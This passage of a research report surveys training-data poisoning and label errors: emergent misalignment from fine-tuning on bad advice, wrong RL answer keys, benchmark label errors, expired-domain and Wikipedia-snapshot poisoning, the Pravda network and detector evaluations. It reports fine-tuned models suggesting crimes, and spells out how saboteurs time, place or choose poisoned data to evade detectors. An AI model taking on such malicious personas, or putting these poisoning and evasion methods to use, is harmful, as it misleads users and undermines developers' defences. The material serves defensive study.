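Fine-tuning on wrong answers can also change behaviour on subjects that the training data never mentions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They asked the models 44 questions and counted answers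 that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A model trained on bad car advice, for example, suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

Wang and colleagues then mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with insecure code it took 75%. Ouyang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour from coding errors at any share. Their finance models behaved normally when half the training answers were wrong, but when three quarters were wrong, they gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 5% to 10% of the time. The share of wrong answers needed to change behaviour therefore depends heavily on the subject, and for health it may be lower than the share needed to visibly reduce accuracy. A company that tests its medical assistant only on medical questions could miss the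 change in behaviour.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found a feature that is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It grew substantially stronger when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, though the model's own answers did not yet show misalignment. Artificially strengthening the feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

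Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, some of them malicious. They think training on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate characters who would give it, and so to pick up their other behavior too. This would explain why training on wrong answers can affect more than the facts a model gets wrong. It is also consistent with how easily the damage was reversed. Training on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, although it was unrelated to code.

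The form of the bad data also matters, and bad answers in the format an assistant uses are a greater risk than unpleasant web pages. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for web documents that activate persona features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers based on the same content did.

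### Wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, the training data consists of problems and an answer key. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program rewards those whose final answer matches the key. A saboteur can therefore ruin the training signal by changing only the key.

A common method, GRPO, compares each solution's reward $R_i$ with the others for the same problem:

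$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Training makes solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If 4 of 16 solutions match the answer key, each match scores about +1.7 and each of the other 12 about −0.6. If the key is wrong, training rewards the solutions that reach the same wrong answer.

Some early results suggested that the answer key hardly mattered. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with rewards given at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. Shao and colleagues also reported large gains from a key in which every answer was supposedly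 wrong.

The choice of model explains much of this. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse under the same treatment. The Qwen model's training data also probably included the test. When researchers gave the model 60% of the text of each problem in MATH-500, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the Qwen model's release. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the usual test probably underestimated the model's initial accuracy because of a mismatch in how it posed the questions, so part of the measured improvement was not real.

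Researchers still disagree about how random rewards raise scores. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that they trigger shortcuts to memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its own training data was not contaminated, and that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), training on strings of random tokens had sharply different effects depending on whether a mathematics instruction came with them, which suggests the training brings out skills the model already has. None of these explanations requires the model to learn any mathematics from the false rewards.

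Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 answers from the supposedly wrong key and found that eight were correct. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and some answers were right but in an unexpected format. After a full check, they removed 16.4% of the problems, leaving 12,769 with wrong answers.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8.5 to 10 points lower when trained on this corrected set of errors than when trained on a clean answer key. This was no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box. The average loss was about 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. With half the answers wrong, five improved training methods, including one designed to correct for wrong rewards, still left the model 3.1 to 7.3 points below its score with the clean key.

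Zhu and Kang conclude that the correct answers hidden in the old key invalidate the earlier findings, but this is only partly convincing. If the loss grows roughly in a straight line between 10% and 100%, removing the last 16% of correct answers should add only about 1.5 points to it. That is too little to explain why Zhu and Kang found a gap of 9 points where Shao and colleagues had reported less than 5. Hidden correct answers also can't explain the gains from random rewards, because random rewards don't depend on a key.

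Whether the errors are random or consistent probably matters more. Random rewards change from one attempt to the next, so no particular wrong answer benefits for long, whereas a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time. Zhu and Kang cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025) in which a model still improved greatly when 40% of the rewards were flipped at random. Angluin and Laird's argument about random labels applies here. A right solution still gets a reward 60% of the time and a wrong one 40%, so right solutions earn more reward over many attempts.

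The errors in Zhu and Kang's main test were also ones the model already tended to make, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B had written them itself. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with the clean key, since it only had to repeat its usual mistakes. Its solutions became shorter, and it settled on its answers sooner. After training, it still solved slightly more problems than before when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given several.

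Training on an answer key of random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 was much worse, and left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. One possible reason is that the GRPO formula gives rarer matches higher scores. If only one solution in 16 matches the random number, it scores about +3.9, more than twice as much as each match when there are four. Training would therefore reinforce lucky guesses most strongly. Zhu and Kang don't test this explanation.

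Researchers also tested the effect of human mistakes. They checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 (62%). Models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. This is better evidence of what happens in practice than the tests with artificial answer keys, because ordinary annotators made the errors and the models were large. However, 62% is a very high error rate, so the result doesn't show what a few mistakes would do.

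Consistently rewarding wrong answers can also change a model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that gave higher scores to inaccurate advice or insecure code, and the model also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. It received only scores and no bad text to imitate, so the harmful behaviour must have come from something it could already produce.

### Share or count

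At all three stages, errors do more harm when they are consistent with each other. In pretraining, models favor a correct solution over scattered false ones. Random rewards tend to cancel out, but rewards from a wrong answer key that repeats the model's own mistakes do not. The evidence for fine-tuning is less direct, because none of these experiments compared scattered errors with consistent ones at the same share of the training data.

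The fine-tuning and reinforcement learning experiments can't separate the effect of the share of wrong answers from the effect of their number, because they kept the size of the dataset fixed. In a set of 6,000, for example, 25% wrong answers always means 1,500. An experiment on false facts comes closer. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an already pretrained model, only on documents that supported 40 false facts. The model accepted 8% of the false facts after training on one document per fact, 28% with 100 documents, and 32% with 500. The share of false documents was the same each time, so the number matters, but increasing it from 100 to 500 per fact added only 4 percentage points.

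For pretraining, the most useful measure is probably the share of text on the same question that is false. Suppose 30 pages in a collection correctly answer an obscure medical question. In the vote model, adding 31 similar pages giving the same wrong answer outvotes them, whether the rest of the collection has a million pages or a trillion. Someone who can edit the existing pages needs to change only 16. But if a larger collection has 300 correct pages on the question, an attacker who adds pages needs 301.

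This would also explain why a fixed number of documents is enough for some attacks. Krestnikov cites Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. A backdoor's trigger is a phrase that clean text doesn't contain, so no clean documents counteract the poisoned ones. But many clean documents contradict a false claim about a common disease, so the number of pages needed to teach a model the claim should grow with the training data.

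Neither measure accounts for the order of the training data. About 140 correct examples, only 2% of the total, undid nearly all the misalignment from 6,000 examples of insecure code because the correct examples came last. A saboteur with a small number of wrong answers would presumably also do the most damage by placing them at the end. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers to prioritize checking the data used late in training.

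## What real datasets and incidents show

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew which records were false because they had put them there. People who study an existing dataset have to find the errors first. With enough checking, they can show that it contains wrong records, and sometimes that a developer trained a model on them. They can rarely show whether an error was deliberate. They can hardly ever say how much worse the errors made the model, because that would require training it again on corrected data, and few developers would pay for that.

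Evidence on deliberate cases is especially limited. Several groups have tried to get false material into training data, and some of it has reached the archives that developers use. But as of late 2026, no one has publicly reported a measured loss of accuracy in a deployed model as a result.

### Wrong labels in well-known test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller searched ten widely used datasets for wrong labels. An algorithm called confident learning flagged labels that a trained model disagreed with. Five paid workers then checked each flagged example, or a random sample of them for the two largest datasets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

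| Dataset | Contents | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photos, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Forum posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photos | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photos, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photos, 100 classes | 5.85% |
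| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |

The average is 3.3%. This is a minimum, because the workers only saw examples that the algorithm had flagged. To find out how many errors it had missed, experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet photos, including 1,000 that it hadn't flagged. They found a problem with 16% of the labels in the unflagged group, which raises the estimate for ImageNet from 6% to nearly 20%.

In about half of the problem cases that make up that 20%, the label was strictly accurate but incomplete. The experts saw the labelled thing in the photo and something else as well, as in a picture of a dog with a tennis ball that is labelled only "tennis ball". By the review's percentages, about 9% of the photos don't show what their label names.

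Tests for language models have similar problems. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, contain an error. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked.

When Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image models before and after cleaning ImageNet's test set, the rankings stayed about the same. On the mislabelled photos alone, however, the rankings changed drastically. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original, wrong labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. One explanation they offer is that large models learn the annotators' habitual mistakes. They estimate that ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 if mislabelled photos rose from about 3% to 9% of the test set.

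The method used to find and correct the errors may account for part of this reversal. The algorithm found ImageNet's errors by looking for labels that differed from ResNet-50's predictions, and the corrected labels were those predictions, once workers had confirmed them. Models whose predictions tend to match ResNet-50's would do well on those labels whatever their size, and ResNet-18 has a very similar design.

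Ordinary labeling errors make sabotage harder to detect. Falsifying 1% of ImageNet's labels would lower its target accuracy from about 91% to 90%, and an auditor who found the false labels would have little reason to suspect sabotage. These figures come mostly from test data, but training labels collected in the same way presumably contain about as many errors. Most ordinary errors are systematic. For example, a tiger is more likely to be labeled "cheetah" than "CD player", so the formula for random flips probably understates the harm.

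### True and false pages in Common Crawl

Mohri and colleagues briefly checked Common Crawl for four MMLU subjects. The table shows the average number of keyword-matched pages that GPT-5 mini put in each group. The last column is the share of supporting pages among those that took a side.

| Subject | Support the answer | Refute it | Related | Unrelated | Share in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
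| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 | 100% |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 | 94% |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 | 94% |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 | 92% |

Supporting pages outnumber refuting ones by at least twelve to one, but this is reassuring mainly for exam questions with settled answers. Mohri and colleagues chose subjects with very rare keywords, which are easy to search for, whereas people who spread falsehoods tend to write about wars and vaccines. A language model made all the judgements. The pages date from before 2023, so they predate most of the propaganda described below.

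An average also doesn't show how the refuting pages are spread across questions. If one medical question in ten had 2.3 refuting pages and the other nine had none, the average would be 0.23, but supporting and refuting pages would be nearly tied on that one question.

A dataset can also get worse when good sources withdraw from it. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted pages from state media in FineWeb, a large public collection of filtered Common Crawl text. They defined state media to include both government-controlled outlets and independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the increase came after mid-2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell sharply. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to publishers opting out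 of web crawling.

State-controlled outlets can be accurate, and the 2025 classification counts even the US-funded Voice of America as controlled. All state media together made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025. Their share is much larger in languages with little web text, at 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones, and in both languages more than half of those pages come from controlled outlets. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Waight and colleagues (2026), in which further pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

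### Merged collections of COVID-19 scans

The best-documented harm from mixing datasets was accidental. In 2020, many researchers hurried to build models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. Most had too few scans of their own, so they merged public collections. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2021) started with 2,212 studies and reviewed the 62 that passed quality checks. It concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods or biased data.

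One problem was overlap between training and test data. People combined several collections and republished the result under a new name, and other teams then merged it with one of the original collections. The same scan could end up in both the training data and the test data, and a model can classify a scan it has memorised without being able to classify new ones. If a model is right on 70% of new scans, and 200 of the 1,000 scans in its test are copies of training scans it has memorised, it will score 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100%, or 76%.

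Mismatched sources did more damage. Some teams took their COVID scans from adults and their comparison scans from a well-known collection of children aged one to five, often without mentioning the children's ages. A model can separate those two groups perfectly by ribcage size. A model that does this will also get a perfect score on test data from the same merged dataset, because every adult in it has COVID and every child is healthy or has some other illness. In a hospital where one in ten adult patients has COVID, the same model would diagnose every adult with it.

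Every label in such a merger can be correct, giving a target accuracy of 100%, so checking the labels would not reveal the problem. The diagnosis is correlated with the collection a scan came from, so a model can learn to identify the collection instead of the disease. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reports that research models did very well on unseen scans from the merged sources but much worse on scans from other hospitals.

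### Web datasets that change after indexing

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with a caption for each picture, and every team that uses one downloads the pictures itself. Whoever controls an address can replace the picture after the list's maintainer has indexed it. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and anyone can then buy them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that for about $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of the pictures in any of ten popular datasets. In COYO-700M, 0.1% of the pictures were already on expired domains on the day the dataset came out, and those domains together cost less than $1,000.

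Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the visits. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they answered each request for a picture with an error message instead of a false picture. To estimate the effect of a targeted attack, they replaced pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. With 1,000 false pictures, about one in 400,000, they could get a chosen picture misclassified 60% of the time. But replacing 0.01% of the pictures at random would hardly change a model's average score, because deep networks tolerate random errors well.

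They also looked for signs that someone had already used the method. Among the larger domains in CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one that now belonged to a domain speculator and returned an advertisement in place of every image. This was direct modification by accident, since each advertisement was paired with a caption written for another picture, and the speculator had probably never heard of the dataset. In LAION-400M, about 183 million pictures had changed in some way within nine months, but a check of a few thousand domains found nothing malicious.

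Text datasets are open to a similar attack through Wikipedia. Developers usually train on copies of the whole encyclopedia, which its operator makes on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes. But the operator copies the articles in a predictable order, so a vandal can insert a false sentence just before an article is copied, and it will stay in that copy permanently.

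Since then, the recommended integrity checks have been added to six of the ten datasets. These checks use file hashes (digital fingerprints that change if the file does), and Carlini and colleagues updated the most popular download tool to support them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper don't include hashes. An attacker may not need to own a domain. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes software that automatically posts comments on many websites, so that crawlers collect the false text along with the rest of the page.

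### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, is an open attempt at sabotage. According to Futurism, the project tries to trick AI companies' crawlers into collecting bad data that will damage the companies' models. A source told the technology site The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

There is no public evidence that the material has entered a training set or made a model worse. A crawler only copies pages, and developers usually filter out most of what their crawlers collect. Developers can also learn what to block from the publicity that helps the project find supporters.

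Even if the bad data got through the filters, it would fall far short of causing the general breakdown the project's supporters hope for. Judging by the pretraining experiments, the project would probably do the most harm with plausible, consistent errors on narrow subjects, which would make a model unreliable on those subjects.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that publish pro-Russian material in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. The network published more than 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual language model. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network collects posts from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and writes nothing itself. It has few readers, and The Decoder reports that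 one of its sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, inferred from how the network's sites look and behave that their real audience is language models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Its researchers write only of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

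Intent is better documented for a different Russian operation, the Social Design Agency. Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg investigation, describes 73 leaked documents. They include a plan for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, with at least 100 items edited each month to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms, and a related plan for a copy of Wikipedia in Armenia. Bloomberg found three such sites, and their hosting company later blocked them.

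Some material from the Pravda network has reached Common Crawl, a source of training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, found 37 of the network's English pages there in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in one monthly release of two billion pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it, but they could still matter on a subject that few other pages cover.

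Developers don't train on everything in Common Crawl. The developers of TildeOpen, for example, removed the Pravda network's domains from their data. But the network's claims can still get in, because it copies material that also appears elsewhere. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), DFRLab also found links to the network's sites on Wikipedia.

DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest, to find out what text had reached a finished model. The model's knowledge ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed, so this couldn't test the Pravda network. But the model did reproduce, almost word for word, an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that made a false claim about US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times.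 The model must have trained on the text, but memorising an article doesn't show that a model will repeat its claims when someone asks about the subject.

Another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, but the same test found no trace of them. DFRLab takes this as evidence that being in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee a place in the training data. That is true, but the test can't confirm it, because a model may not memorise a page that appears only once or twice in its training data. Many pages from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, are empty in the archive because they load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run.

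### Chatbots that cite Pravda

The network became widely known in March 2025, when NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories. NewsGuard reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes that figure. It objects that NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts or its scoring rules, that it used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and that it didn't separate repeating a claim from flagging it as disinformation.

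The same paper reports a test from April 2025 with 13 prompts and four chatbots, repeated to give 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but backed up a falsehood in only four. Almost all the links came from Microsoft's Copilot, in response to prompts about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. The paper concludes that the cause is "data voids", subjects with few reliable sources, and that there is little evidence of grooming.

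These two explanations are compatible, since flooding the web should work best in a data void. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 416 answers came from only 13 prompts.

Neither test shows what was in the training data, because chatbots can search the web before they answer. Search is the more likely source in these early tests, since Common Crawl had only 37 of the network's English pages a few months earlier. The source affects the remedy, because a developer can block a site from search results immediately, but removing what a model learned from it requires more training.

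Later tests gave very different results, mainly because they asked different questions:

- In a Demos study of 3,000 answers from five models, about one in six supported or amplified claims from a Russian front group, and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).
- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% and 71% of answers on contested topics. The study deliberately chose subjects with little mainstream coverage.
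- The German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited the Pravda network in two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*.

These percentages don't measure how often ordinary users see propaganda. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month in the European Union. But it multiplies survey results, population figures and Google search trends, so an error in any of them carries through to the total. Its first step, for instance, treats the number of people who use chatbots for news as the number of visits they make.

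Someone could test the effect on training directly by training the same small model twice, with and without the 40,000 archived pages, and asking both versions about the claims the network repeats most, with web search turned off. This would take fairly little compute.

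## How well data-quality metrics reveal degraded data

The simplest data-quality metrics, such as checks for duplicates or impossible values, require only the dataset. Others require a trained model whose predictions a team can compare with the recorded answers. The most reliable require the correct answers for at least a sample of the records.

The international standard ISO/IEC 5259-2, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), lists accuracy among the inherent characteristics of data. Its accuracy measures include the four below, shown with the earlier example of a husky labelled "wolf".

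| Measure | What it checks | The mislabelled husky |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic data accuracy (Acc-ML-1) | Whether a value has a valid form, such as "wolf" and not "wlof" | Passes |
| Semantic data accuracy (Acc-ML-2) | Whether a value is right for this record | Fails |
| Risk of inaccuracy (Acc-ML-4) | Whether there are outliers among the values | Usually passes |
| Data accuracy range (Acc-ML-6) | Whether values lie in a required interval | Does not apply |

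All four measures need a reference, according to *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (2026), while others, such as label completeness, need only the data. The reference for syntactic accuracy can be a list of permitted labels, which any team can write, but for semantic accuracy it has to be the right answer for each record, which the team lacks. The standard also leaves organisations to choose their own measures and acceptance criteria, so a supplier could deliver a long quality report that gives no figure for semantic accuracy.

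### Checks that need only the data

*Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025) describes how common software tools assess accuracy. The tools compare individual values with expected formats, data types, ranges and lists of accepted values. They also check for indirect signs of errors, such as a change in a column's distribution, an unusual relation between two columns, or an anomalous row.

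These checks catch crude damage. A range check would reject the used-car records in which random noise moved the year by 160 years, but would accept a car dated three years too early. A duplicate check would find the web domain that returned the same advertisement in place of every picture. It can also prove that a labeling error exists, because if the same photo is labeled "dog" in one record and "wolf" in another, at least one label is false.

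A careful saboteur can falsify labels without changing any metric based on label counts. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 photos, half labeled "dog" and half labeled "wolf", and he falsifies 7,600 labels. If he only changes "dog" to "wolf", the share labeled "dog" drops from 50% to 42.4%, whereas chance would rarely move it by more than 0.3 points. If he instead changes 3,800 labels in each direction, the share stays at 50%.

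Mixing datasets is easier to detect than editing records, because a second source usually differs in image sizes, date formats and mix of classes. But these differences don't show whether the second source is worse, because a better one would trigger the same warnings.

Outlier removal works best on random errors, which create unusual combinations of features and label. Researchers have repeatedly shown that it can miss errors chosen to look ordinary.

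### Confident learning on ten records

The simplest model-based check is the training loss, which is high when a classifier gives the recorded label a low probability. But a large network can memorise false labels, and their loss is then low too.

Confident learning, the method behind the label audits in the previous section, uses predictions only for records that the model hasn't trained on. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, divide the data into four parts, train on three and predict the fourth, and repeat this until every record has a prediction. For ten photos, the result might look like this:

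| Photo | Label | Probability of dog | Probability of wolf | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | 0.9 | 0.1 | dog |
| 2 | dog | 0.9 | 0.1 | dog |
| 3 | dog | 0.8 | 0.2 | dog |
| 4 | dog | 0.8 | 0.2 | dog |
| 5 | dog | 0.6 | 0.4 | not counted |
| 6 | dog | 0.2 | 0.8 | **wolf** |
| 7 | wolf | 0.1 | 0.9 | wolf |
| 8 | wolf | 0.1 | 0.9 | wolf |
| 9 | wolf | 0.6 | 0.4 | not counted |
| 10 | wolf | 0.8 | 0.2 | **dog** |

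The next step is to set a threshold for each class. It is the average probability of the label among the records that carry it:

$$t_{\text{dog}} = \frac{0.9+0.9+0.8+0.8+0.6+0.2}{6} = 0.70 \qquad t_{\text{wolf}} = \frac{0.9+0.9+0.4+0.2}{4} = 0.60$$

A photo counts as a dog if its probability of "dog" is at least 0.70, and as a wolf if its probability of "wolf" is at least 0.60. A photo that reached both thresholds would be assigned to the class with the higher probability. Photos 5 and 9 reach neither, so the method leaves them out. A simpler rule that always chose the more likely class would have flagged photo 9, but its 0.6 probability of "dog" is low compared with what this model usually gives dogs.

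The counts then go into a small table:

| | Probably a dog | Probably a wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "dog" | 4 | 1 |
| Labelled "wolf" | 1 | 2 |

Photos 6 and 10 are the suspected errors. To estimate the corruption rate, the method scales each row up to include the photos left out of the count. One in five of the counted "dog" labels and one in three of the counted "wolf" labels look wrong. Applied to all six "dog" labels and all four "wolf" labels, those rates give 1.2 and about 1.3 errors. The estimate is therefore about 2.5 wrong labels in ten, or 25%, although a usable estimate would need far more than ten records. The team can then remove or check the two photos and train again.

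Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones under three conditions. First, the chance of a false label may depend on a record's true class but not on the individual record. Second, each label must be more likely to be given to a record of its own class than to a record of any other class. Third, the model's predictions may be inaccurate, but not by enough to put them on the wrong side of a threshold.

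Deliberately chosen errors break the condition about individual records. If a saboteur labels nearly every husky "wolf", a dog's chance of a false label depends on its breed, and the model learns from the other huskies to classify such dogs as wolves. Photos 7 and 8 could then be mislabelled huskies to which the model gives a 0.9 probability of "wolf", and photo 6 could be the one husky still labelled correctly. The method would flag photo 6, and deleting it would leave every remaining husky labelled "wolf".

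A flagged label isn't always false, even in data that nobody has deliberately degraded. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that 645 ImageNet images of missiles are labelled "projectile", a broader category that is also correct. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the label errors confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10 didn't match those that people recognised.

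Influence scores estimate how the loss on chosen test records would change if one training record were removed. A record is suspicious if removing it would lower the loss. This could expose the mislabelled huskies, but only if the test records include correctly labelled huskies. Even then, removing any one mislabelled husky may change the loss very little, because the others would still train the model to make the same error.

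### Detection rates for random and chosen errors

Wrong labels are easiest to find when the errors are uniform, meaning that every wrong label is equally likely. *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (2026) tested several methods of detecting wrong labels on satellite and aerial images with artificial errors. Their precision and recall ranged from 0.4 to 1, and both were highest for uniform errors.

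Errors that depend on a record's content are harder to detect and repair, as *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) explains. In one test, the paper's repair method reached 95% precision, but about 10% of the labels were still wrong afterwards.

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, October 2026) tested detectors on labels that an attacker had chosen by optimisation. The attack, called FLIP, changes 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels and none of the images. In one version, training on these labels creates a backdoor that makes the network classify 99.7% of trucks as deer if they carry a faint wave pattern. Accuracy on ordinary photos also fell, from 92.6% to 89.5%.

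The table shows how many correctly labelled images each detector would delete to catch 90% of the false labels. The percentages are shares of the 48,500 correctly labelled images.

| Detector | Attack on trucks and deer | Attack on dogs and cats |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 14,382 (30%) | 29,393 (61%) |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 (23%) | Not reached, even with half of the data deleted |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 (18%) | 23,617 (49%) |
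| SPECTRE | 8,555 (18%) | Not reached, even with half of the data deleted |
| Prototype check | 69 (0.1%) | 2,082 (4%) |

The first four detectors use a network that has trained on the false labels. Training loss compares the network's predictions with the labels, and the other three search its internal features for unusual groups of images. The prototype check takes its features from DINOv2, a public image network that has never trained on CIFAR-10's labels. It averages the features of each class and flags an image whose features are closer to another class's average than to its own class's average.

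Dey and Islam argue, with a convincing test, that the source of the features matters more than the statistic. They applied one simple check, counting how many of an image's nearest neighbours have a different label, to three sets of features. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On images of dogs and cats, the AUROC was 0.546 with features from the network trained on false labels, 0.967 with DINOv2's features, and 0.995 with features from the same kind of network trained on correct labels. In learning the false labels, the first network had grouped the mislabelled images with the class they were wrongly assigned to.

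A team that suspects its labels are wrong should therefore check them with a model trained on other data. Such a model is easy to find for animal photos, but a bank may not have one for its own loan records.

The comparison puts SPECTRE at some disadvantage because it had to identify the affected class itself. When Dey and Islam specified the class, SPECTRE's results on dogs and cats came close to those of the prototype check. SPECTRE found 83% of the false labels and deleted 1,739 correct images.

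A method with a higher detection score can still be worse at removing a backdoor. On dogs and cats, confident learning had a slightly higher AUROC than the prototype check, 0.959 against 0.951, with both using the same DINOv2 features. But when Dey and Islam deleted the same number of images by each method and retrained the network, the backdoor still worked 67% of the time after confident learning, compared with 26% after the prototype check. AUROC measures the ranking of all 50,000 images, but each method deletes only the few thousand at the top.

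The neighbour check should also be better at catching random label errors than deliberately chosen ones. Dey and Islam counted the images in each class that would pass the check with a particular false label because at least half of their neighbours had that label too. No truck would pass as a deer, but 265 of the 5,000 dogs would pass as cats. The number was 43 or lower for 86 of the 90 possible pairs of classes. In total, at most 1% of all possible label changes would go unnoticed, so the check should flag about 99% of random flips if the other labels are correct. A saboteur would choose from the remaining 1%, which includes the dogs that would pass as cats.

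An attacker can evade detection even more easily if he knows which detector the team uses. When Dey and Islam let the attacker choose flips that would pass the prototype check, that check's recall on dogs and cats fell to 1.4%. The neighbour check, which had done worse in every earlier comparison, still caught 58.5% of those flips. At the same strictness, the attacker could find only 5 flips that would pass the neighbour check, compared with 579 for the prototype check. This attacker could choose only which examples to flip, so one who could also redesign the attack might do better.

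The experiment covers one small dataset and four pairs of classes, three of which were among the hardest to defend. The attacker wanted to plant a backdoor rather than lower overall accuracy, but the detection rates should still be relevant to ordinary sabotage because they measure how often false labels are found.

### Well-written falsehoods

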